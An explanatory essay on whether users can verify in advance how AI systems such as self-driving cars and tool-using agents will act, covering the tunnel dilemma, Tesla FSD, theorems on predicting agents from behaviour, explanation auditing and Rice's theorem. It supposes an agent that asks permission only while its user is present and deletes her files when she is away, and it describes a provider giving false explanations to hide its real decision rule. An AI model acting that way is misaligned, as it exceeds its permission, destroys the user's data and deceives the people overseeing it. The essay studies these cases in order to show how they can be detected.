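# Can a user verify in advance what an AI system will do in a safety-critical situation?

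## What it means to verify an AI system's behaviour in advance

Verifying an AI system's behaviour in advance means establishing, before relying on the system, how it will act. Users, meaning people who own or rely on a system but did not build it, have the most reason to want this. They want it most for safety-critical situations, where the system's choice can seriously harm people, property or data. In the well-known tunnel problem, a self-driving car with one passenger is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either go straight on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. The owner would like to know beforehand which it will do.

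In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, was less interested in whether a car should save a child or its passenger than in who should decide. Engineers would normally make that choice when designing the car. Millar objected that for the passenger it amounts to an end-of-life decision, which hospitals leave to the patient. A dying person chooses whether to have CPR, and a doctor who imposed an answer would be acting paternalistically. Millar's *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016) extends the argument to implanted defibrillators and home-care robots, and locates the paternalism in the machine's code and settings, where users are unlikely to notice it.

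Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) also reports a poll of just over 110 readers, 93 of them men and 20 women, in which 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. Asked who should decide, 44% named the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is no guide to public opinion. One respondent, in Robohub's follow-up article, suggested that buyers already make a moral choice when they pick one manufacturer's car over another's, since each may have different values built in. Buyers can make that choice only if they can find out what the values are. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, the philosopher Patrick Lin advised manufacturers to make the car's ethics programming transparent so that users know what to expect. The question of who should decide had become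 tied to the question of who is told, which legal duties to inform users have since addressed in part. Users need to be told early because, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out, an override is no help when there is no time to react.

All of this assumed that the system's response was set in advance and could be disclosed to the user. Millar, for example, said in Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars* that the car "will be programmed to respond a certain way". That was a natural assumption, but it is false for many current systems.

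The same problem arises with software that doesn't control a physical machine. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by using tools. Suppose an agent has access to its user's files, mail and payments, and one evening the user tells it to back up a year's video footage by morning. The backup drive is full, so the agent can finish the job only by deleting older files from the drive or buying online storage with the user's card. It could also stop and ask, which the car in front of the tunnel cannot do, but whether it will stop is one of the things the user would like to know in advance.

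### Four things a user may want to establish

"How will it act?" can stand for several different claims, and people slide between them easily. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *π* be the system's decision rule, meaning whatever determines its action in a given situation, whether somebody wrote it down or the system learned it. For a situation *s*, the resulting action is *π(s)*. A user may want to establish:

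- which action the system will take in a named situation: the value of *π(s)* for one particular *s*;
- that it will never take certain actions: *π(s)* lies outside some forbidden set for every *s* in a stated range;
- how often it will fail: the probability that *π(s)* is a failure, when situations turn up as frequently as they do in ordinary use;
- that the system now running is the one that somebody assessed: today's *π* is the *π* that produced the evidence.

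(Many language-model agents choose their output partly at random. For them *π(s)* is a set of probabilities, and the honest answer about the full drive might be "asks 97 times in 100, deletes 3 times".)

Evidence about how often a system fails can leave a user unable to predict what it will do in the named situation. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called FSD (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's count of one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver, and notes that nobody independent has audited the figures. Even if they are accurate, the owner can't learn from them what the car would do in the tunnel. A car that always hits the child and a car that always hits the wall would each add one crash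 to the count, so the two could have identical records. Similarly, an agent that goes wrong in one task in 10,000 may be going wrong at random, or it may delete the files every time a drive is full, which happens once in 10,000 tasks, and handle everything else well.

A guarantee about forbidden actions can leave just as much open. If the user never gives the agent any card details, it cannot buy storage with the card, but the user knows no more than before about whether it will delete the files. Preventing the purchase may even make deletion more likely. Sometimes a guarantee does settle a particular case. For example, a car that provably never leaves its lane can do only one thing at the tunnel. Inferring a general guarantee from particular cases is much less reliable. Even if the agent stopped and asked in a hundred trials, it might not always do so, and a single deletion would disprove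 the guarantee.

Users can easily forget to check which system is running, because a product often keeps its name when the system behind it changes. In November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to its first US customers and described it as an upgrade to every part of the driving network. Version 14 had arrived in October 2025, and whatever an owner had learned from a year of driving with it was evidence about a different decision rule. Cars with Tesla's older computer run a cut-down "v14.3 Lite", so two neighbours who both have FSD may have different systems. Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but has not defined the interventions it counted or stated the baseline. One of its self-driving leads, Phil Duan, wrote that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and shows up only over millions of miles. If he is right, no owner can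 confirm the improvement, or notice a modest deterioration, from behind the wheel. Changes to an agent can be even harder to see, because the model behind it often runs on the developer's servers and the user sees only a name.

So a developer who presents a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) needs to state which of these claims each piece of evidence supports.

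### Why there is no rule to look up

A thermostat follows a rule that anyone can read, such as turning the heating on below 19 degrees. A coded braking rule can be nearly as plain. Suppose a car divides its distance from an obstacle by its closing speed, and brakes fully when the result is below 1.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, an obstacle 25 metres ahead gives a result of 1.25 seconds, so the car brakes. At 40 metres the result is 2 seconds, so the car does not brake yet. As long as the sensors measure correctly, anyone who has the rule can work out how the car will respond in cases that nobody has tested. If this rule is the whole program, the car in the tunnel case will brake and go straight on, because the program has no instructions for steering.

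A learned policy is a decision rule stored in a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with no readable list of conditions and actions. Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's learned policy in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Each car has seven or eight cameras that produce 5-megapixel video. Thirty seconds of this video, together with the route and the car's own motion, amounts to roughly two billion tokens, the units in which the network takes its input. The network turns them into roughly two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. Tesla's earlier software identified vehicles and road edges in one part and planned a path in another. The current network has no such explicit step between the cameras and the wheels, and Elluswamy conceded that the older design was much easier to debug.

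Tesla gave up hand-coding such decisions because of cases like one Elluswamy showed, in which a large puddle lies across the car's side of a two-way road. Drivers normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but here the view is clear and nobody is coming, so going round is sensible. To code this, an engineer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of a puddle and the risk of the wrong lane, then do the same for every other pair of considerations that can arise on a road. Elluswamy says "you can't write it in code, at least not very well". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and said that a network trained on human driving learns values aligned with what humans value. That may be so, but knowing how the network learned its behaviour doesn't tell an owner what that behaviour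 is. Robohub's readers, for example, split 64 to 36 over the tunnel, and the network's training on human driving doesn't show an owner which group it resembles.

Several writers think the tunnel dilemma is the wrong focus. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an objection by the philosophers Nyholm and Smids that in a real emergency the outcomes are uncertain, events unfold continuously, and the task is to manage probabilities of harm, with no moment at which the car picks a victim. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) prefer to study everyday dilemmas, where automated cars often appear to stick to a traffic rule that a human driver would sensibly bend. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* recommends examining the objectives that engineers set for the system and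 how it trades values against each other. This is good advice where engineers wrote the objectives down, but it is harder to follow where the system learned its trade-offs from human driving and they are spread across its weights.

These are strong reasons against designing cars around the tunnel case. They are weaker reasons for dismissing the owner's question, though they do show that it is badly posed for a learned policy. The network receives pixels, and an enormous number of inputs fit the description "a child in the mouth of a tunnel", with different light, speeds and distances. The network may go straight on for some of them and swerve for others, so there may be no single answer for the manufacturer to disclose.

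An AI system's explanation of a past decision does not by itself verify what the system will do next. According to Elluswamy, engineers can prompt Tesla's network to state in plain language why it made a decision, and he thinks this helps with safety. He also said that the control actions are the only output that matters in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. The explanation is therefore a further output of the network, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that turned the wheel. Many explanations can also fit a decision that is already known, whereas a prediction made beforehand can be tested because it can turn out wrong. "It braked because a ball rolled into the road" becomes evidence about the future only once someone infers that the car will brake for the next ball and then checks. Version 15 of FSD does offer predictions of a kind, since arrows on its screen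 show the car's planned turns. These concern the road the car is on at that moment, so they don't help an owner who wants to know how it will handle a tunnel next month.

### Verifying, predicting and trusting

Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking a system against a specification, a statement of what it should do. Whether the specification is a good one is a separate question, which they call validation. An owner might verify that a car never leaves its lane and still object to the rule. Verification requires a definite claim and evidence that someone else could examine. Prediction requires less, because a person who has watched an agent for months may guess correctly that it will stop and ask, without being able to show why anyone should believe it. Verification is also possible without prediction, since a proof that a car never exceeds 130 km/h does not show how fast it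 will take the next bend. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, which can grow after a month of smooth driving and can exist with good evidence, bad evidence or none.

Any claim worth verifying holds only under some conditions. The maker states these conditions in the system's operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, tasks or tools for which it says the system works. The privately owned cars that come closest to driving themselves have narrow operating domains. Engineers class these cars as Level 3, which means that the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (S&P Global, 2026) describes German systems that until recently worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. It reports that BMW is dropping its system from this year's 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz is likely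 to do the same in two of its models. China approved two Level 3 electric sedans in December 2025. *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* (People's Daily) describes one with a blue dashboard light that comes on only on designated stretches of road, where the pilot cars may drive themselves at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside the zones of its own taxi service.

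A single-lane mountain road fits none of the German or Chinese operating domains, so for the owner of such a car, the answer to the tunnel problem is that the system should not be driving there. The operating domain is one of the few things about these systems that a user can read. The agent's equivalent would be a list of the tools and kinds of task that its developer supports, but "looking after a backup drive" is much vaguer than a stretch of motorway.

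A system can encounter unfamiliar situations even inside the domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use, and it can happen on an approved road in good weather. Elluswamy remarked that most driving sampled at random from Tesla's cars is "boring highway driving". His team therefore searches the fleet's recordings for edge cases, the rare or unusual situations at or beyond the limits of what a system was built and tested for. With the agent, the shift may come from the user's habits. Its developer may have tested it on tidy folders, while this user keeps the only scan of a house deed in a folder named "temp".

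How much anyone can find out also depends on their access. Developers have white-box access, which means they can inspect a system's weights, code and internal computation. They can also stage situations. Tesla's engineers use a neural network simulator that generates video for all eight cameras at once and responds to the car's steering. They can rerun a year-old failure with a new version of the driving network, or alter a recorded drive so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. Presumably they could also simulate the tunnel. Someone with black-box access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. Independent auditors often have only this access, unless the developer grants them more. So do most users, although some developers publish their models' weights, which gives white-box access to anyone with the hardware and skill to use them.

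Black-box access is of some use to the agent's user because she can fill a spare drive with worthless files, give the instruction, and watch what the agent does. The car's owner cannot put a child in the road to test the car, so he can only observe how it handles the situations it happens to encounter.

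## What observed behaviour and explanations can prove about untested situations

An owner who has watched a car for a year, or a user who has run her agent through a hundred trials, has a record of what it did in the situations that came up. Predicting what it will do in other situations requires extrapolation, and several mathematical results limit how far anyone can extrapolate. Most of these results are negative, but each depends on assumptions about what the observer can do and what kind of system is being observed, so they do not justify some writers' conclusion that verification is hopeless.

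### What a complete record leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers something close to the best case for an observer. The observer cannot see inside the system, but can see the information it had at each decision, the action it took, and how well things turned out. The record is so long that chance does not distort it, and it includes every available action, so the observer knows what each one leads to in the situations recorded.

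The authors also assume that the system is competent. It uses an internal model of the world's causal relations to work out what each action would bring about, then picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is. In the environment where the observer watched the system, this model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every action, which the authors call *grounding*. A real system only has to behave as though it had such a model; it need not literally contain one.

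A system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action because some other action scores higher under every internal model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every action but one. Weak predictability is often enough for safety. The agent's user needs to know that it will not delete her files when the drive is full, even if she cannot tell whether it will ask her or buy storage.

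The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure and outcome are also each either 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is good. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The hospital then starts using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows the outcome for each type, without and with the drug, under two internal models the system might have.

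| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | No drug: treatment 0 | No drug: treatment 1 | Model A, with drug: treatment 0 | Model A, with drug: treatment 1 | Model B, with drug: treatment 0 | Model B, with drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
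| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, treatment 1 does better on average (0.6 against 0.4), so the system chooses it. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works every time and treatment 0 works half the time. Anyone going by this record would expect the system to keep choosing treatment 1 once everybody's blood pressure is 1, probably with more confidence than before.

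That expectation could be wrong. Models A and B both reproduce the record exactly. They also make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing. Their predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. Under model A, the expected utilities are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so the system stays with treatment 1. Under model B, they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it switches to treatment 0. More data from the same patients would not distinguish the models, since both would still fit it. Model B is not especially contrived, as it describes what a doctor would call a drug interaction.

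The agent with the full backup drive could surprise its user in the same way. Suppose it stopped and asked in all hundred trials, and she was at her desk each time and answered within a minute. It may have asked because deleting files scores badly in its internal model, or because asking was the quickest way to finish while she was there. Either reason would produce the same hundred trials. But if she goes to bed one evening wanting the backup done by morning, the second reason would favour deleting files without waiting for her answer, while the first would still count against it.

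### When an observer can rule an action out

The observer knows from the medical record how each treatment turns out for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was 1 anyway. For the other 60%, the average outcome under either treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40%, so its expected utility with the drug is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works for half of them, so its expected utility with the drug is between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

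Theorem 1 of the paper turns this reasoning into a general test. Suppose that something fixes one variable at a certain value. For each action *a*, let *p(a)* be the share of the record in which the variable already had that value when the system took *a*, and let *u(a)* be the average utility in those cases. An observer can rule out action *b* if, and only if, there is some other action *a* for which

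*p(a)·u(a) > p(b)·u(b) + 1 − p(b)*

The left side is the worst that *a* could do in the new situation, and the right side is the best that *b* could do. In the example, the left side is 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right side is 0.8 for treatment 0, so the test fails by 0.4. With the treatments swapped, the worst for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best for treatment 1 is 1, so the test fails by 0.8. The strong part of the theorem is "only if", which means that whenever the inequality fails, two internal models fit the record perfectly but disagree about whether *b* is the better choice.

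The full theorem also lets the system see some context before it acts, such as the patient's age. Let *q(a)* be the share of the record that has both the fixed value and the same context, and let *u(a)* now be the average utility in those cases. The test becomes

*q(a)·u(a) / (q(a) + 1 − p(a)) > (q(b)·u(b) + 1 − p(b)) / (q(b) + 1 − p(b))*

This requirement is demanding. With the example's success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of patients had a blood pressure of 1 without the drug. Even if treatment 1 always worked in such patients and treatment 0 never did, the share would still have to exceed one half. This minimum applies whenever the choice of action does not affect how often the value occurs, as in the example. So if an outside change creates a situation that was rare in the record, which is the kind a user most wants to know about, the observer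 cannot rule out any action from the record alone.

Bellot and his co-authors then relax their assumptions one at a time, and most of the relaxations make prediction harder. If the internal model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), the two shortfalls in the example grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88. If the system notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the left side must exceed the right by more than that threshold. The system may also have learned to pursue a stand-in for the utility that the observer measures. If the stand-in is good with a probability of at least 0.9 whenever the measured outcome is good, the shortfalls are at most 0.64 and 0.82. If no link between the stand-in and the measured utility is known, the shortfalls can reach the maximum of 1, and the record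 is useless for this purpose.

The kind of change also affects what an observer can rule out. In one variant, the hospital moves the system to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1 for reasons nobody has identified. The observer knows the new percentage but still can't rule out either treatment. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no record of any kind can rule out any action. A record from several environments gives tighter limits than a record from one. Knowledge of the causes at work also tightens the limits. For example, the observer might know that among patients with the same value of some third, measured variable, any association between blood pressure and outcome is causal.

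The theorem assumes that the system maximises some utility, which may not be true of a real system such as a network that Tesla trained on human driving. Dropping that assumption only adds to the decision rules that could have produced the record, so the negative half of the theorem still holds. The positive half is less secure, because an observer who rules out an action relies on the system being a competent maximiser of something the observer can measure. Under the theorem, every internal model that fits the record also counts as possible, however unlikely it is. An engineer may have good grounds for thinking that trained networks usually behave like model A, and those grounds would justify a prediction but not prove it.

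There are two ways around the theorem. Someone who could read the agent's internal model would see whether it was A or B, although access to a network's weights falls far short of being able to read a world model from them. Someone who can stage the new situation doesn't need to extrapolate. The agent's user can fill her spare drive, give the instruction and leave the room, which adds the evening case to the observed behaviour.

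### Explanations from a remote service

Users can also ask for reasons. A true reason is more useful than one more observed decision because it also applies to other situations. If a bouncer turns someone away from a club "because of your white shoes", he should turn away everyone else in white shoes too. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, asked whether users can rely on such reasons when the system runs on someone else's server and they see only its decisions and explanations.

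They treat an explanation as a rule that whenever the stated circumstances hold, the stated decision follows. The person at the door can check that she is wearing white shoes and that the bouncer has kept her out, but she can't tell from her own case whether the bouncer always keeps out people in white shoes.

A dishonest provider can exploit this. Suppose its real decision rule uses a feature it wants to hide, as when a bouncer turns people away for the colour of their skin. For each request, the provider first makes the decision with the real rule. It then constructs another rule that ignores the hidden feature but gives the same answer for this person, and presents that rule as the explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack. Exactly half of all yes-or-no rules that use only permitted features give the required answer for any particular person, so the provider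 can always find one. Therefore, no method of checking a single explanation can reveal whether it describes the real rule.

The false explanations can be detected, but only by comparing several cases. If the real rule depends on the hidden feature, there must be two people who are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. Otherwise the permitted features would settle every decision. In one example, a club secretly turns away guests aged 60 and over. Two guests, aged 49 and 62, both arrive in disguise and wearing socks, and only the younger gets in. The bouncer cannot then claim that he refused the older guest because of the disguise. This is called an incoherent pair, and finding one is enough to expose the provider.

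Finding a pair can take a lot of work, and the only guaranteed method is to try every possible input. The paper tests a more realistic search on 30 small neural networks trained to predict credit risk from a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, each described by 24 features. Four features were treated as ones a bank would want to hide: employment, age, sex and status, and being a foreigner. Their values were swapped between real customers to measure how often the prediction changed. Swapping all four changed it in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. At those rates, a user would have to test about 106 or 1,700 pairs, respectively, to have a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those numbers are for 99.9%.) A user who finds no conflict still has no proof that the provider is honest.

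These numbers are manageable for a determined person with an automated script, provided the service doesn't block her for sending too many requests. The harder requirement is that she must already suspect a particular feature, so that she can vary it while keeping the rest fixed. The agent's user can do this to some extent. If the agent explains that it spared a folder because the files were recent, she can make two folders with equally recent files and different names. Agents' output is often partly random, so she would have to run each test several times before treating a difference as a contradiction. The car's owner can't construct such pairs on the road.

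An explanation also has to be definite before anything can contradict it. A bouncer who says only "not tonight" gives no reason that his other decisions could contradict, and a system's remark that it "acted out of caution" is just as hard to test. The result holds even if nobody lies, because a false reason from Tesla's network looks the same from outside whether it is an accident or an invention. Access to the model weakens the result. An engineer who has the real decision rule can vary the hidden feature directly, as many times as she likes, and the provider can't substitute a different rule for her tests.

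### How many cases an audit of explanations needs

Customers could pool their cases, or a consumer group could do it for them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases they would need. Their theory covers local explanations, each of which combines a region of cases around the one being explained with a simple rule that is supposed to match the system's decisions in that region. "For any obstacle between 20 and 30 metres ahead, at this speed, the car brakes" is a local explanation of a braking decision. The explanation is worse the more often the car does something else for obstacles in that range.

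The auditor receives randomly drawn cases, each with the system's decision and the explanation for it. She wants to estimate what share of the explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the system in more than a chosen fraction *γ* of the cases in the region it covers. To test one explanation, she needs other cases inside the same region, so the audit depends heavily on *locality*, written *λ*, the share of all cases that fall inside the smallest region any of the explanations covers.

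Writing *ε* for the error that the auditor will tolerate in her estimate, the lower bound on the number of cases is roughly

*constant / (ε·λ)*

(The exact exponent on *λ* is slightly below 1 and approaches 1 as *ε* shrinks.) With fewer cases than this, every auditing method goes wrong at least a third of the time on some system and set of explanations. The paper also describes a method that works, and the number of cases it needs grows no faster than 1/*ε*² + 1/(*λ·γ*²·*ε*²), apart from logarithmic factors. Both expressions grow roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*. If the smallest region shrinks from one case in a thousand to one in a million, the audit needs about a thousand times as many cases.

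Regions can easily be that small. In an example constructed in the paper, the cases lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of values that describe a case. The system gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a case on the outer sphere is explained with a ball-shaped region and a straight dividing line, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases. With ten values per case, that is one case in 19,683. With 24 values, as in the German credit data, it is one in 94 billion, and a single frame from one of Tesla's cameras has millions of values. The spheres are artificial, though, and real images are far more orderly than arbitrary points in a space with that many dimensions. For the explanation tools that people use on images, the paper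 argues from published examples that the regions are tiny, but it includes no measurements of them. According to the paper, auditing is feasible for tables with few columns using Anchors, a tool that looks for the largest region in which the decision stays the same.

The breadth of an explanation matters to a user because it affects both how much the explanation predicts and how soon it can be tested. "The car brakes for anything solid in its lane" applies to many situations, so it predicts a lot, and anyone who collects cases can soon test it. An explanation that holds only for this ball, at this angle and in this light, predicts almost nothing, and hardly any further cases will test it.

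Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee trust in it. That seems too strong if it is meant to cover everyone with black-box access, because the theorem concerns auditors who receive cases at random. A user who can choose her own inputs can pick them from the region she wants to test. She needs to know which inputs in that region are realistic, since the theory weights cases by how often they occur, and this may be hard to judge for camera images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with fuller access to the model, but they say only that such access could remove the obstacle. Even after a successful audit, explanations could match the system's decisions and still mislead in some other way.

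### Scores for individual features

Many explanations give each input feature a score that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can predict from these scores what would happen if a feature changed. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the system's output for a given case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is *linear* if, for a system that adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

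Suppose a car's network sets the braking force from a single input, the distance to an obstacle. The baseline is an obstacle 100 metres away, where the car does not brake. The obstacle is now 30 metres away and the car is still not braking. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score as the present output minus the baseline output, which is 0 − 0 = 0. A car that would brake fully at 29 metres and a car that would never brake both get this score, so a user who reads it as "distance makes no difference here" could be wrong.

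The main theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, no test based on the scores can tell them apart better than a coin toss in the worst case. If a test detects a rising response at least 80% of the time in every system that has one, it also raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time in some systems with a falling response. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case in question and any score, some system has both, because its behaviour further away, near the baseline, can be chosen to produce that score. This requires a class of systems flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

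A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the scores work well for the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring how fast the output changes at the exact case in question, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images.

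Access to the model's internals does not solve this problem. Integrated Gradients already uses the network's internal derivatives, and even perfectly calculated scores are consistent with opposite behaviours. A simpler system or a narrower question does help. Most methods give the right answer for a system whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and measuring the rate of change is reliable for very small changes in the input.

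For a question about a few features, a user who can query the system can change those features and observe the output, which can give an answer that a sophisticated explanation cannot. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know whether any of ten features matters, meaning that a 5% change in the features would move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 queries, she has a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. However, she must know in advance how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is infeasible for whole camera images.

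*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which was checked by computer, starts from the fact that equally good models can disagree about which features matter. A ranking that an owner learned for one version of a system may therefore no longer hold after retraining, even if the new version performs just as well.

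### What Rice's theorem rules out

All the results so far concern a verifier who lacks information, but Rice's theorem applies even to one who has the complete code. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it returns the square of any number it receives. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a procedure can easily check.

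Suppose a checker could take any program and always report correctly whether it will ever delete a file. Given another program that deletes nothing, and an input for it, one could write a new program that runs the original on that input and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if the original finishes, so the checker's report would reveal whether the original finishes or runs forever. Determining this is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve it for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with this version of the argument, in which a harmful action takes the place of an output. If a program does delete a file on some input, running it on that input will eventually show this, but no finite number of runs can show that it never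 will.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The paper concludes from this that some AI systems will be safe even though nobody can prove it within the chosen formal system.

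Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for *every* program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints "hello" and stops can verify that it will never delete a file. The argument from Gödel has the same gap, since the existence of some safe systems that can't be proven safe doesn't show whether a given system is one of them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts the theorem and argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start, because the difficulty lies in checking an arbitrary AI after it has been built.

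The theorem also doesn't rule out verifiers that sometimes decline to answer. Many programming languages already check each program automatically before it runs and reject any that breaks certain strict rules, including some that would have caused no trouble. A safety checker could likewise approve only the systems it can prove safe. Users would lose some good systems, but they could rely on every approval to the extent that the proved property was the one they cared about.

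The theorem also assumes that programs can run without limit. A network that takes a fixed-size input and produces one steering command always finishes, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* notes that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems of this kind. In practice there are far too many inputs to test, because the number of possible five-megapixel images with 256 brightness levels per pixel is about twelve million digits long. Proofs about particular networks therefore have to cover huge sets of inputs at once, which researchers have managed for some networks and some properties. An agent that writes its own code and runs with no time limit is much closer to the unlimited programs in Rice's theorem. A developer who caps its steps and memory makes it finite again, although still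 far too large to check case by case.

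## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Testers can try only some of the inputs to a car or an agent, so they have to calculate how often the system could still fail. A user can do the simplest version of this calculation herself.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability *p*, and its success on one task has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through one task is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets through *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

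(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 30 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 9.5%, at 95% confidence. This is weak evidence, since an agent that fails one task in 20 would still complete all 30 about a fifth of the time. The limit falls to about 3% after 100 tasks without a failure and about 1% after 300. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tasks, or more than eight years if the user ran ten a day. If one of her first 30 tasks fails, the limit rises to about 15%. For cases where she wants more than 95% confidence, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning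 therapies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. At 99%, the limit after 30 tasks without a failure is 14%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular agent is safe. If the agent fails more often than the limit, the user had less than a 5% chance of seeing this many trials without a failure.

The user also has to notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm in any study that found none. If the user reads only the agent's closing message, she may count a task as a success even though the agent deleted a file that she won't look for until months later.

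The limit applies only to the kind of situation she drew the trials from. If she fills the same spare drive with the same files 300 times, the limit applies to that one situation, and she has learned little about her other tasks. If she counts 300 of her ordinary tasks, it applies to that mix of tasks. Repeating an input adds nothing if the system always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer who replays one recorded car trip 300 times through such a network has run only one trial.

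### The RAND calculation for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car that matches this rate has a failure probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Solving the formula for *n* gives

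*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 274.8 million

which they round to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

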